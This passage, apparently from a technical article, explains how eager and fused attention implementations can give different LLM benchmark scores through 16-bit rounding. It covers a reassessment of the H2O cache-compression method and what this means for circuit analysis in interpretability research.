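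One of the six, H2O, decides what to keep by adding up attention weights, so it had to run with eager attention, while the others ran with PyTorch's fused attention function. On a scale from 0 to 1, H2O scored 0.133 lower on average than the best simple rule, and at first this looked like a weakness of the method.

Luo and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-7B with both implementations on the same questions, using texts of about 8,000 tokens. Without compression, the model's score fell from 0.897 with the fused function to 0.611 with eager attention. Across 600 matched pairs of runs, including some with compression, the average fall was 0.221, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.188 to 0.255. The implementation alone could account for H2O's whole deficit, so Luo and colleagues withdrew their claim about its rank.

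The likely cause is 16-bit rounding. Fused kernels keep attention scores in 32 bits on the chip, while eager attention usually writes them to memory in 16. In float16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are less than 0.01 apart, so rounding them hardly affects a softmax. But numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can shift a score by up to 0.25 and change its exponential by up to 28 per cent. A model with very large scores could therefore work well with a fused kernel and badly without one. Luo and colleagues compared the implementations on only one model, so the size of the fall may be unusual.

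A researcher who switched to eager attention to read the attention weights would have been explaining a model that failed many questions it answered correctly with the fused kernel. Researchers tend to trust eager attention and treat the fused kernel as an approximation, but here eager attention was the less reliable of the two. Measuring task performance with both implementations before the analysis would have revealed the problem.

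Luo and colleagues tested a benchmark ranking, and the other comparisons tested texts, accuracy or gradients. To test a claim about a mechanism, a researcher would have to repeat a whole circuit analysis with each implementation and compare the heads it selects, the tokens they attend to, and the effects of patching them. Repeating the analysis several times with the same implementation would show how much the results vary without a change of implementation. Large effects on short prompts, such as the reversal of GPT-2's preference between "Mary" and "John", are much larger than ordinary rounding differences. Rounding could much more easily affect whether a borderline head passes a threshold, how gradients rank components, and the results of patches judged by long generated answers.
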